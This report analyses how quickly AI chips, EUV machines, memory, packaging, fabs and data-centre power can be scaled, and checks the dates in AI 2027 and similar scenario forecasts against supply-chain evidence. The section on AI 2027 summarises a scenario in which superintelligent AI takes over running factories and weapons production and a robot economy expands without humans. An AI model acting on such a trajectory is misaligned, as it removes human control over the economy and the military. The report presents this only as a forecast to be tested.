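# How fast AI's physical infrastructure can be built: testing the timelines in AI scenario forecasts

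## What the scenarios say will be built, and by when

An AI scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence might develop, with enough detail for readers to check it against events. Forecasters adopted this form because most talk about the future of AI, such as the claim that it will change everything, is too vague to be proved wrong. If forecasters predict that factories will make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, readers can check then whether they were right.

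The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Alexander is a blogger who turned the group's material into a readable story. The team of five wrote the scenario one period at a time, from the present day to an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI models take over the work of AI research during 2027. In October of that year it splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending, and the later dates below come from the race ending.

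### From chip factories to robot factories

The scenarios describe construction as well as software. Factories called fabs make chips on silicon wafers, and the Taiwanese company TSMC owns most of the fabs that can make the best AI processors. Each processor then goes through advanced packaging, which joins it to high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed it data quickly. Cloud and AI companies install the finished units in data centres, which need land, permits and a great deal of electricity.

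In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first uses its models to speed up AI research. By September 2027 the company runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about fifty times human thinking speed, but it still has too few chips for all the experiments. From 2028 a far more capable successor model directs human workers, and later robots, in building factories, weapons and more robots.

Forecasters count the computing power in this chain in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia processor that AI companies bought in bulk in 2023 and 2024. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's five authors, worked out its chip figures in a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). It converts other chips by their raw calculating speed, so Nvidia's R200, which Dean expected to be the standard chip by the end of 2027, counts as about six H100e. A forecast in H100e is therefore about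 total computing power, which the industry can reach with more chips or better ones.

Data centre power is measured in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some figures cover only the computers (IT power), while others cover the whole site, including cooling and networking (facility power). An H100 chip draws 700 watts, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, quotes an estimate of about 1,400 watts per chip when the rest of the data centre is included (*IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness). Dean's figures are for the whole data centre.

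These forecasts are easy to misread if one confuses the stock, the total installed at a given moment, with the flow, the amount added over a period. In Dean's table, the world makes 25 million H100e in 2026 and 60 million in 2027, while the stock grows from 40 million to 100 million during 2027. He therefore expects 60% of the computing power installed at the end of 2027 to have been made that year. At his 550 watts each, the 60 million new H100e need 33 GW, which raises his total from 29 GW in 2026 to 62 GW in 2027. Companies would have to bring online more AI data-centre power during 2027 than the whole world had at the start of the year.

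An important factor is lead time, the time between deciding to build or order something and having it in use. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated lead times of perhaps a year for AI chips, about two years for an efficient gas-fired power plant and a decade for a large nuclear one. By those estimates, a company that wanted a new gas plant running in December 2027 had to commit to it by about the end of 2025.

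The rest of this report depends on the distinction between a scenario's dynamics and its timing. The dynamics describe which developments drive which others, and in what order. The timing is the dates and durations of those developments. Someone can accept that more chips lead to automated AI research, and automated research to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task), and still think the dates are years too early.

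Kokotajlo and colleagues were less committed to the dates than the title suggests. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match humans generally, but their medians, the years by which they put the odds at even, were somewhat later. They also thought the progress they described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

### The dated claims in *AI 2027*

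The table lists the physical claims from the story and from Dean's supplement. It includes superintelligence because the rows below depend on it.

| Date | What exists or happens | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 10 million H100e worldwide | Stock |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain's linked campuses hold 2.5 million H100e and draw 2 GW, after $100 billion of spending | Stock |
| Late 2026 | 38 GW of AI power worldwide, 33 GW of it in the US; OpenBrain needs 6 GW | Stock |
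| December 2027 | About 100 million H100e worldwide | Stock |
| December 2027 | About 60 GW of AI power worldwide, 50 GW of it in the US; the leading company uses about 10 GW | Stock |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | Event |
| 2028 | The US and China set up special economic zones for new factories and labs, with AI as central planner and "red tape" waived | Event |
| 2028 | The AI promises the US military new weapons, in a sentence that includes the words "within a few months" | Event |
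| End of 2028 | The zones produce a million new robots a month | Flow |
| 2029 | The US and China are both "bristling with new weapons"; late in the year, new zones open around the world | Stock |
| 2030 | The robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and goes on expanding without humans | Stock |

Some of these entries are less firm than they look. The 38 GW for late 2026 comes from the story, but Dean's supplement has 29 GW for the same year, so anyone grading the forecast has to choose. How large the American share of the power looks also depends on the comparison. Dean compares 50 GW with total US generating capacity, about 1,350 GW, and gets around 3.5%. But power plants do not all run all the time. Drawing 50 GW around the clock for a year would use about 440 terawatt-hours, roughly a tenth of the 4,250 or so that US plants generate annually by Aschenbrenner's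 figure.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a variety of robots but don't break down the million robots a month by type. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates 2025 production at roughly 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms. A million a month is 12 million a year, about eighteen times the total for all three types.

In the story, the zones then use most of their new manufacturing capacity to build more manufacturing capacity. If they had to rely entirely on what they made themselves, the robot economy would have a doubling time (the time a growing quantity takes to double) of about a year. It doubles faster than that at first because it can buy materials and equipment from the human economy and cannibalise that economy's old machinery. The present world economy takes roughly twenty years to double.

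The claim about weapons is the least precise. In the story, the superintelligent system Agent-5 promises weapons "capable of resisting whatever China can produce within a few months", where "within a few months" could apply to the American weapons or the Chinese ones. Either way, one country produces new weapons within months, and by 2029 both have them in large numbers. The examples range from insect-sized drones that poison infantry to new intercontinental missiles and interceptors. Almost none comes with a number, though Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest a few thousand for a fleet of underwater drones that would follow enemy nuclear submarines.

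### How other scenarios compare

Aschenbrenner's forecast is about ten months older and covers a different quantity, the size of the largest training cluster, meaning the chips that work together to train one model. He took the historical growth in computing power behind the largest AI training runs, about 3.2-fold a year, and extended it to 2030. In Situational Awareness, the largest cluster reaches about 1 GW and a million H100e around 2026, 10 GW and 10 million H100e around 2028, and 100 GW and 100 million H100e around 2030. Its cost rises from tens of billions of dollars to more than a trillion, and the 2030 cluster would need over 20% of US electricity production. He called these rough back-of-the-envelope calculations.

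Each of those figures is for one cluster. Aschenbrenner forecast a single cluster of 100 million H100e in 2030, which is as much computing as Dean expected the whole world to have at the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner expected companies worldwide to ship about 100 million H100e of AI chips during 2028, which is consistent with Dean's forecast of 60 million a year earlier. Their power estimates for 100 million H100e differ, at 100 GW for Aschenbrenner and about 60 GW for Dean, mostly because Aschenbrenner assumed one kilowatt per H100e and Dean expected newer chips to need much less.

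Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race, projects about 370 GW of AI computing worldwide by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. The forecasters borrowed heavily from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 estimate was 435 GW by 2030, but lowered that figure because they expect supply shortages, above all of the machines that print advanced chips, to slow growth. Their starting point is twice the 15 GW in Dean's table for the end of 2025, so the forecasts may differ partly because they count existing capacity differently.

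Europe 2031 also shows why the unit matters. In the scenario, China has about 11% of the world's AI computing measured in gigawatts but only about 5% measured in H100e, because Chinese hardware uses more electricity for the same work. A country can therefore build many data centres and still be short of computing power. In the epilogue, Europe decides in 2026 to build far more of its own capacity, but because of lead times most of the extra capacity comes online in 2030 and 2031.

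The most recent of these scenarios is of another kind. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, and described it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it the US and Chinese governments agree to hold back AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Nobody can mark such a document wrong because governments did something else. It does contain one forecast, though, since the group writes that without the agreement superintelligence would have come in 2030. (The group's other revisions to its dates are a longer story.)

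Plan A also has an industrial boom. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that both monitor, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A. Even so, the economy would roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

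### Which claims need superintelligence

The table's rows before the December 2027 superintelligence are a different sort of claim from the rows after it. The chips, data centres and power up to the end of 2027 come from companies placing ordinary orders on a very large scale. A superintelligence that appeared in December 2027 would come too late to add to that month's totals.

Dean describes his estimates of chip production, and of who will own the chips, as relatively informed and independent of the scenario, and most of the rest of his supplement as "far more conditional" on its rapid AI progress. His production estimate does depend on the scenario, but only slightly. He assumes that AI-designed chips raise the average efficiency of the 2027 output from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100. Without that gain, production in 2027 would be about 55 million H100e instead of 60 million, which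 would leave a stock of roughly 95 million.

In Dean's projections, yearly spending on AI data centres rises from $400 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2027, and the leading company's revenue goes from $14 billion to $140 billion, largely because businesses pay for AI agents that can do the work of remote workers. This growth doesn't require superintelligence, but it does depend on customers, and companies would order fewer chips if AI products disappointed their buyers.

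For robots and weapons, the speed of construction comes from the AI itself. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month about twelve months after superintelligence, half the time that Aschenbrenner allowed for one gas-fired power plant. Kokotajlo and colleagues base this pace on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. In the scenario, the zones mostly convert existing plants, governments waive the permits, investors put in trillions of dollars, and displaced workers earn high wages following instructions sent through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that superintelligent managers would do all this faster than wartime governments did.

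How fast AI's infrastructure can be built depends on how much of the lead time goes to thinking, negotiating and waiting for approval, which better management could cut, and how much goes to pouring concrete, shipping machine tools and testing finished products. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* forecasts that growth in physical production will start after the rapid improvement in AI and will be slower at first. AI would begin by directing human labour, and fully autonomous robot factories would come later. Kokotajlo and colleagues broadly endorse Forethought's analysis, and their own scenario follows the same order but moves much faster.

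"Needs superintelligence" may be slightly too strong a label for the robot claims. In Plan A, AI systems at about the level of the best human experts already produce yearly doublings in the 2030s, and superintelligence comes only at the end. So the AI Futures Project evidently thinks that very large numbers of expert-level AIs would be enough for fast industrial growth. The claims still depend on AI that can run factories and do most kinds of work without much human help, whereas Epoch AI's robot study assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers are in charge throughout. Someone who believes in *AI 2027* could accept every number in that study and keep the scenario's dates by arguing that Epoch AI left out the AI that would speed up production.

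The two groups of claims therefore call for different evidence. Chip shipments, satellite photographs of building sites and utility records can show fairly directly whether 100 million H100e and 60 GW are on the way. No superintelligence has ever run a factory, so the evidence on robots and weapons has to be indirect: past surges in production, the time new weapons have taken to reach armies, and economic models of machines that build machines. The later dates all depend on superintelligence arriving in December 2027, so it helps to treat them as intervals. Production reaches a million robots a month a year after superintelligence, and a robot economy that expands without people comes a little over two years after it. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, the date Plan A gives for a world without its agreement, the same intervals would put the million robots a month in about 2031 and the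 self-sufficient robot economy in 2032 or 2033.

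## Supply-chain models of how many AI chips can be made

Analysts who forecast chip output usually split production into stages, estimate how much each stage can handle in a year, and let the tightest stage set the total. If fabs could print processors for 30 million H100e next year but memory makers could supply only enough for 20 million, the forecast is 20 million. The stages that come up again and again are these:

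| Stage | What happens | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Extreme-ultraviolet light prints the finest patterns on wafers, for both processors and memory | ASML, a Dutch company and the only commercial maker |
| Wafers | Fabs turn silicon discs into processors | TSMC, with about 90% of the market |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Memory makers stack memory chips and wire the layers together | SK Hynix (about 60%), Samsung and Micron |
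| Advanced packaging | The processor and its memory become one unit | Mainly TSMC, with a process called CoWoS |

The market shares come from Dean (April 2025). Many of the factories used for AI chips also supply phones, laptops and ordinary servers, so for most stages a forecaster needs to know both the total capacity and the share that AI companies can get. The share is usually less certain.

### The sum behind 100 million H100e

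Dean expected the world's AI computing power to grow about 2.25-fold a year. He multiplied a 1.35-fold annual increase in computing power per unit of chip area by a 1.65-fold annual increase in the total area of AI chips made, which gives about 2.23.

| Year | AI chip area made (in H100-sized chips) | Performance for the same area (H100 = 1) | Output in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million |
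| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million |

The 1.35-fold yearly gain is a historical trend that Epoch AI measured, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. The R200 has a sixfold gain over the H100 but uses about 2.4 times the silicon, so the gain for a given area is about 2.5-fold over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

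The 1.65 is much more of a judgement call. TSMC had expanded its packaging lines 2.5-fold in 2024 and planned to expand them 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Memory makers had also expanded HBM 2.5-fold in 2024, and SK Hynix expected demand to grow 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean guessed that packaging and HBM would both beat these 1.6-fold rates and double every year. He then divided by 1.2, which gives about 1.65, because each generation is harder to make. HBM stacks, for instance, were going from 8 layers to 12 and then 16, and more layers mean more ways to ruin a stack. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so his estimate is close to the manufacturers' 1.6.

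The two guesses don't have to cancel out, though. If suppliers had only met their own 1.6-fold plans and the extra difficulty was real, production would grow 1.33-fold a year, 2027 output would be about 31 million H100e instead of 60 million, and the stock at the end of that year would be about 65 million. If capacity instead doubled every year and the extra difficulty didn't reduce output, the stock would be about 165 million. Both cases keep everything else in Dean's table, so plausible changes to these two guesses alone could move the 100 million estimate a long way in either direction.

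Dean thought the supply of wafers was very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. In 2023, AI processors used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced families of production lines (5-nanometre and 3-nanometre), and some of those lines reportedly ran at 70% of capacity. He wrote that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would use no more than about 40% of the lines by 2027. Four doublings of 3% make 48%, but TSMC was also adding about 15% to its capacity each year, which lowers the share to below 30%.

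He expected wafer supply to become the limit after 2027, slowing the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Because chips would also improve, total computing power would still grow roughly 1.7-fold a year. He gave the 1.25 figure in a single sentence, and it is hard to derive from his other numbers. His table has AI using about a seventh of those production lines in 2027, which leaves room for several more years of growth at the old rate. Perhaps he doubted that TSMC would take capacity away from phone makers.

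### Why attention moved to EUV machines

Wafers became scarce sooner than Dean expected. Dylan Patel described the shortage in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview. He said that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC replied, roughly, that it had sold out and could find perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chip factories and data centres and sells the data. He argued that the industry's limit keeps moving towards whatever takes longest to expand. In his account, the limit was packaging a few years ago and power more recently. It is factory space in 2026 and 2027, and will be the machines inside the factories by 2028 or 2029.

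An EUV machine prints one layer of a chip at a time. Workers coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, the machine projects a pattern onto it, other tools etch the pattern in, and the wafer eventually comes back for another layer. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 printed layers, of which about 20 need EUV. Patel went from there to gigawatts like this:

1. One gigawatt of data centre filled with Rubin, Nvidia's newest family of chips, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips, 6,000 of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 of memory.
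2. The 3-nanometre wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million in all. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine prints about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year.
4. Two million divided by 590,000 is 3.4, and Patel calls it three and a half machines per gigawatt.

Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to ship about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, bringing the total to about 700. If all 700 were used to make AI chips, they could produce enough chips for 200 GW a year.

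Patel thought ASML would struggle to increase production faster because its machine is so hard to make. A laser hits droplets of tin to produce light, and a set of near-perfect mirrors guides the light to the wafer. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people there work on them. He said ASML's supply chain has more than ten thousand suppliers. Many of those suppliers did not believe the demand forecasts either. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion and the gigawatt they support costs about $50 billion, so the shortage has little to do with what AI companies can afford.

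A ceiling of 200 GW a year is high compared with most of what the scenarios need. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked about adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of that capacity. Dean's 33 GW of new chips in 2027 would need about 115 EUV machines, roughly a third of those in place at the start of the year. EUV supply is therefore little reason to doubt *AI 2027*'s figures for 2027. It matters much more for later forecasts. Aschenbrenner's single 100 GW cluster for 2030 would occupy about half of the world's EUV machines for a year.

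### Is three and a half machines per gigawatt right?

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour looks low. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, nl, a chip-industry forum user, noted that ASML's specifications for recent models are about 165 to 220 wafers an hour, two to three times as fast. If those speeds held in a working fab, the ceiling would rise to 400 to 500 GW a year. One possible reason for the gap, also suggested by nl, is that ASML quotes speeds for a particular dose of light, and a fab that gives each wafer a larger dose prints fewer of them.

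Patel's wafer count also looks odd next to Dean's. Dean estimated that the world would make 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027, enough for 33 GW. About 60 chips that size fit on a wafer, which implies about 12,500 wafers per gigawatt. Patel's figure is more than four times that. He was counting a whole Rubin system, which also has general-purpose processors and networking chips, and fabs discard some defective chips, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

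Whether wafers are scarce in 2027 depends largely on how much silicon goes into a gigawatt, and the two analysts' figures for that differ widely. By Patel's ratio, Dean's 33 GW would need about 150,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips a month, roughly the figure that Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, used for all 3-nanometre production. By Dean's ratio, it would need about 35,000. The choice of ratio affects EUV demand less, because memory accounts for much of the EUV work. With Dean's wafer count in place of Patel's, a gigawatt needs about two EUV machines.

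A rough check also supports Patel's estimate. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) cites an estimate by Enverus, an energy data company, that AI used 20–25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025. Europe 2031 puts AI data-centre capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year, which implies that the world added about 16 GW during 2025. At three and a half EUV machines per gigawatt, that is about 57 machines, or around a fifth of those in use. The two estimates come from different people and roughly agree.

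Patel's ratio seems about right for recent chips on the machines fabs have been using. It is probably too pessimistic for 2030, because he deliberately left out improvements in the machines.

### Europe 2031's ceiling

Europe 2031 uses Patel's estimate to check its forecast of about 370 GW of AI computing by 2031. It assumes about 700 machines by then and calculates that they could make chips for 780–870 GW from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI, the total would be 390–430 GW, slightly more than the forecast.

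Patel's inputs give nearly the same range. The number of machines starts at 250 to 300 at the beginning of 2026 and grows by 70, 80, 90, 95 and 100 over the next five years (the 90 and 95 are estimates for years for which he gave no figure). New machines take months to install and test, so the calculation includes only those in place at the start of each year. The total for 2026 to 2031 is 2,730 to 3,030 machine-years. Dividing by 3.5 machine-years per GW gives 780 to 866 GW.

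The 370 GW includes the 30 GW that already existed when 2026 began, so the machines have to supply about 340 GW of new capacity. AI would need 40–44% of all EUV work over the six years. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the total.

| Assumption | New AI capacity, 2026–2031 |
|---|---|
| All EUV work goes to AI | 780–870 GW |
| Half goes to AI | 390–430 GW |
| 30% goes to AI | 230–260 GW |
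| Half goes to AI, and machines print 150 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 780–870 GW |
| *Needed for the Europe 2031 forecast* | *about 340 GW* |

Europe 2031 calls the half-share figure a "conservative upper bound". That description fits the printing speed but doesn't obviously fit the share, which is at least double what Enverus estimated for 2025. Enverus expects AI's share to reach only about 30% by 2030, with most of the growth coming from new machines and little from capacity that now serves other products. With a 30% share and Patel's speed, the world would fall about 80 to 110 GW short of the forecast.

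Enverus's own forecast is lower still, at 25 GW of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. Some of the gap may come from differences in what is counted. Enverus estimates that 1.2 GW of AI chips were made in 2023, while Dean's figures for that year come to 2.6 GW because he included cooling and everything else in the data centre. If Enverus counted only the chips, its 25 GW would be more than 50 GW in Dean's terms, close to the roughly 60 GW that Patel's ratio gives for a 30% share of 700 machines. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world will add about 70 GW in 2031.

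The AI Futures Project has also lowered its 2030 forecast from 435 GW to 300 GW, according to an earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast. The Europe 2031 team extended the new curve by a year to get its own number. The amount of EUV work required helps explain the cut. Reaching 435 GW by the end of 2030 would have taken 62–69% of the world's EUV work from 2026 onwards, while 300 GW takes 41–46%.

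### ASML's own plans

Patel's forecast that ASML would not pass 100 EUV machines a year until the end of the decade was out of date by the summer of 2026. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. In April 2026 it expected to ship at least 60 that year and to be able to make at least 80 in 2027. By July it expected to ship about 65 in 2026, planned 30% more capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware calculated in *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) that this would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

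In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even two increases of 30% would not meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to do more, especially from 2028 (ASML, *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Some chipmakers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

Part of the increase comes from building each machine faster. ASML needed about 22 weeks to assemble and test one and wants to cut that to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The same clean rooms could then turn out about 40% more machines. Two increases of 30% add up to 69%, so faster assembly alone won't get ASML to 110 machines. New buildings won't help in time. ASML began building a second large campus near Eindhoven in September 2026, but the first phase is due only in 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook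 as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

The faster plan would raise the ceiling by only about 3%, from 780–870 GW to about 810–890 GW. It assumes 65, 85 and 110 new machines in 2026 to 2028, and 110 a year after that. The increase is small because machines that fabs already have or were about to get anyway will do most of the work through 2031, and a machine that arrives in 2030 has only a year to contribute.

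Speed matters more than extra deliveries because chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they already have. ASML's current model is rated at 230 wafers an hour. A successor due in 2027 is rated at 260, and the company expects to reach about 330 by 2031 with a brighter light source. Many of the upgrades for older machines are software that takes little time to install. ASML sold €3.3 billion of upgrades and services in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than it had forecast, mainly because of demand for upgrades. If the whole fleet sped up by a third, the ceiling would rise by a third, about ten times the effect of the extra deliveries.

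### Memory and packaging in 2026

The shortage has done the most visible damage at the HBM stage. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data, but it is much faster. In Patel's example, one stack of the newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second across 11 to 13 millimetres of the processor's edge, while ordinary memory in the same space moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. Because edge space is limited, a processor with ordinary memory would spend most of its time waiting for data.

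Memory makers lost money in 2023 because prices were so low, and they stopped building fabs. Patel says that prices took about a year to reflect the demand from AI, and that the makers took another three to six months to start building. He expects no significant new fab space until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, the makers are increasing output at existing sites, and Micron has bought an older fab in Taiwan.

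TSMC and SK Hynix gave their growth rates, about 1.6-fold a year each, in early 2025. Machine orders are a more recent guide to memory makers' plans. In July 2026 ASML expected its sales to memory makers to rise 75% over the year, against about 25% for advanced processor fabs. Chipmakers have told ASML that they expect demand to exceed their supply until at least 2028. These figures don't show how much HBM will be made in 2027, but they suggest that memory makers are now spending as if growth will be closer to Dean's doubling than to SK Hynix's 1.6-fold.

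Opinions on packaging differ more. In June 2026, Enverus called it the main near-term bottleneck. Patel considers packaging much simpler than making the chips and quicker to expand, and lists it among the shortages of earlier years. *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, a July investor newsletter by capitalregimeintelligence, described packaging as slowly improving and HBM as tight, though this was the writer's own ranking and not a measurement. Packages are also getting bigger and more complicated, so a line that handles more silicon each year may not produce many more finished units. Dean's deduction for difficulty was meant to account for this.

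### Whether high prices can loosen a limit

A model with fixed capacities leaves out what people do when something becomes very expensive. The quickest response is to outbid other buyers. Patel says memory prices have roughly tripled, adding about $100 to the cost of an iPhone's main memory. Apple can absorb some of that, but makers of cheap phones mostly can't. He expects worldwide phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027, and the memory that would have gone into those phones can go to AI. But to make the 192 gigabytes of HBM in one Nvidia B200 chip, manufacturers have to give up the ordinary memory of about 50 to 60 iPhones.

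Buyers can also keep old chips running, which increases the total number in use without raising yearly production. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and operate over five years, and Patel has seen AI companies agree to pay $2.40 an hour to use two-year-old chips for another two or three years.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, went further and suggested that chipmakers could go back to 7-nanometre fabs, which can work without EUV machines. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does about a third as many calculations a second as the newer B100, but some of that difference comes from better design, which engineers could reuse in 7-nanometre chips. He guessed that global 7-nanometre capacity was similar to 3-nanometre capacity and might supply another 50 or 100 GW.

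Dylan Patel replied that raw calculating speed understates the difference, because large models run across many chips at once and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. He said the B200's generation is about 20 times as fast as the H100's on some large models when users want quick answers, although its raw speed is only two or three times higher. But both generations come from essentially the same manufacturing process, so his example is evidence of how much design and networking can improve performance. He acknowledged that only some of those improvements would carry over to 7-nanometre chips. He thinks chipmakers could turn to the old fabs if computing became valuable enough, but he doesn't expect that to happen.

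High prices have done much less to increase the supply of new machines. ASML traditionally raised prices only as its machines improved, which Patel considered remarkably generous for a company with no competitors. It has since negotiated higher prices with its main customers, which will take full effect from 2028. But ASML already knew that customers wanted more machines, and it still can't build them fast enough.

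Skilled people may be harder to obtain than any of these inputs. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), concluded that a shortage of human expertise would probably keep AI chips from providing more than 10^36 calculations in total by 2034. They thought this made some early scenarios for transformative AI less likely. That limit would not constrain the hardware in *AI 2027*, though, because Dean's 100 million H100e, running at full capacity for a year, would do about 3 × 10^30 calculations, roughly 300,000 times fewer.

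Of these responses, taking memory and wafers from phones and laptops probably offers the most extra AI capacity before 2028, but that supply will run out. Patel notes that Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so there is less and less left to take, and further growth needs new fabs.

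## How long chip factories take to build

On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, and that there are "no shortcuts". By that estimate, a fab that broke ground in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, would reach full output between April 2028 and April 2030.

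### From permits to working chips

Before it can build, a chipmaker needs a large plot on ground that doesn't shake, about five million gallons of water a day, steady electricity and skilled workers nearby, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the US it also needs environmental permits, most of which come from state and local governments, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. Air-quality permits can take 12 to 18 months for a large project, though the Environmental Protection Agency has set a goal of deciding within six months. A federal subsidy can also trigger a full environmental review. Such reviews averaged four and a half years across all kinds of projects between 2010 and 2018.

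Builders then put up the shell, which accounts for 20–40% of the cost. Inside it they fit out the clean room, where filters keep dust off the wafers and pipes bring in gases and very pure water. Chipmakers then start installing the tools. A single EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers, and a fab also needs many machines for etching, coating and inspection. Engineers qualify the line by running test wafers and adjusting the machines until the chips meet the design. Even then, many of the chips on each wafer don't work. Chipmakers spend much of the ramp-up raising the yield, the share of chips that work, while they install the remaining tools.

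These stages overlap, and a fab can be called finished at several points. The date a company gives for a fab is usually the start of volume production, which can come a year or two before full output.

### Construction times by region

VerWey compiled construction and production dates for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, the fabs started production 682 days after construction began.

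| Region | Average days from construction start to production, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Build times have since diverged by region. In the 2010s, fabs took an average of 642 days to build in Taiwan, 675 in China and 918 in the US, where the average had been 665 in the 1990s. Between those two decades, the number of new fabs built per decade fell from 55 to 22 in the US and rose from 14 to 95 in China.

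VerWey attributes part of the delay to US permitting, but his measure makes that hard to show. The 918 days begin with construction, when a company already has most of its permits. Something else must have slowed construction, plausibly lost practice, since American contractors were building fewer than half as many fabs as before. If so, the full gap between the US and East Asia is wider than these figures suggest, because they leave out most of the time spent on permits.

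A fab's size seems to have surprisingly little effect on how long it takes to build. China's largest fabs, which can process at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 655 days on average, less than the average for all Chinese fabs. Builders of a big plant can presumably hire more crews and work on several parts at once.

The averages are biased towards fast projects, because VerWey counted only fabs that were producing by December 2020. A fab that broke ground in 2018 and took three years isn't in the data. He also left out expansions of existing fabs, which is how TSMC and Samsung often add capacity.

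### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's site in Phoenix is the best-documented recent case, and its dates have moved in both directions.

| Fab | TSMC's first target for production | Later targets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2024 | 2025 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 2026 | 2028, then second half of 2027 | Tools going in; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
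| Third | End of the decade | 2028 at the earliest | Under construction |

TSMC announced the project in 2020, and the first fab reached volume production more than four years later. President Biden attended a ceremony for the first equipment in 2022, according to the Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Installing the tools, qualifying the line and starting production therefore took about two years, roughly as long as VerWey's average for an entire project.

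The second fab should go through those steps much faster. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, put the start of tool installation in October 2026, which leaves nine to eleven months before production. The article also reported that TSMC had cut the time it needs to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five, as it got to know local suppliers and regulators.

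Focus Taiwan described the second fab's move from 2028 to 2027 as a response to American customers who wanted chips sooner. But the 2028 date was already a delay, and the fab will still start about a year later than TSMC first planned. The fab's building was complete by January 2026, according to the earnings call quoted by SemiWiki, and the tools began to arrive around nine months later. Some of that time probably went on the clean room, but construction speed was evidently not the only thing that set the schedule.

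After TSMC's October earnings call, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reported that the third fab could contribute from 2028. President Trump attended a ground-breaking for the site's fifth phase on 4 December 2026.

### Fabs begun for the AI boom

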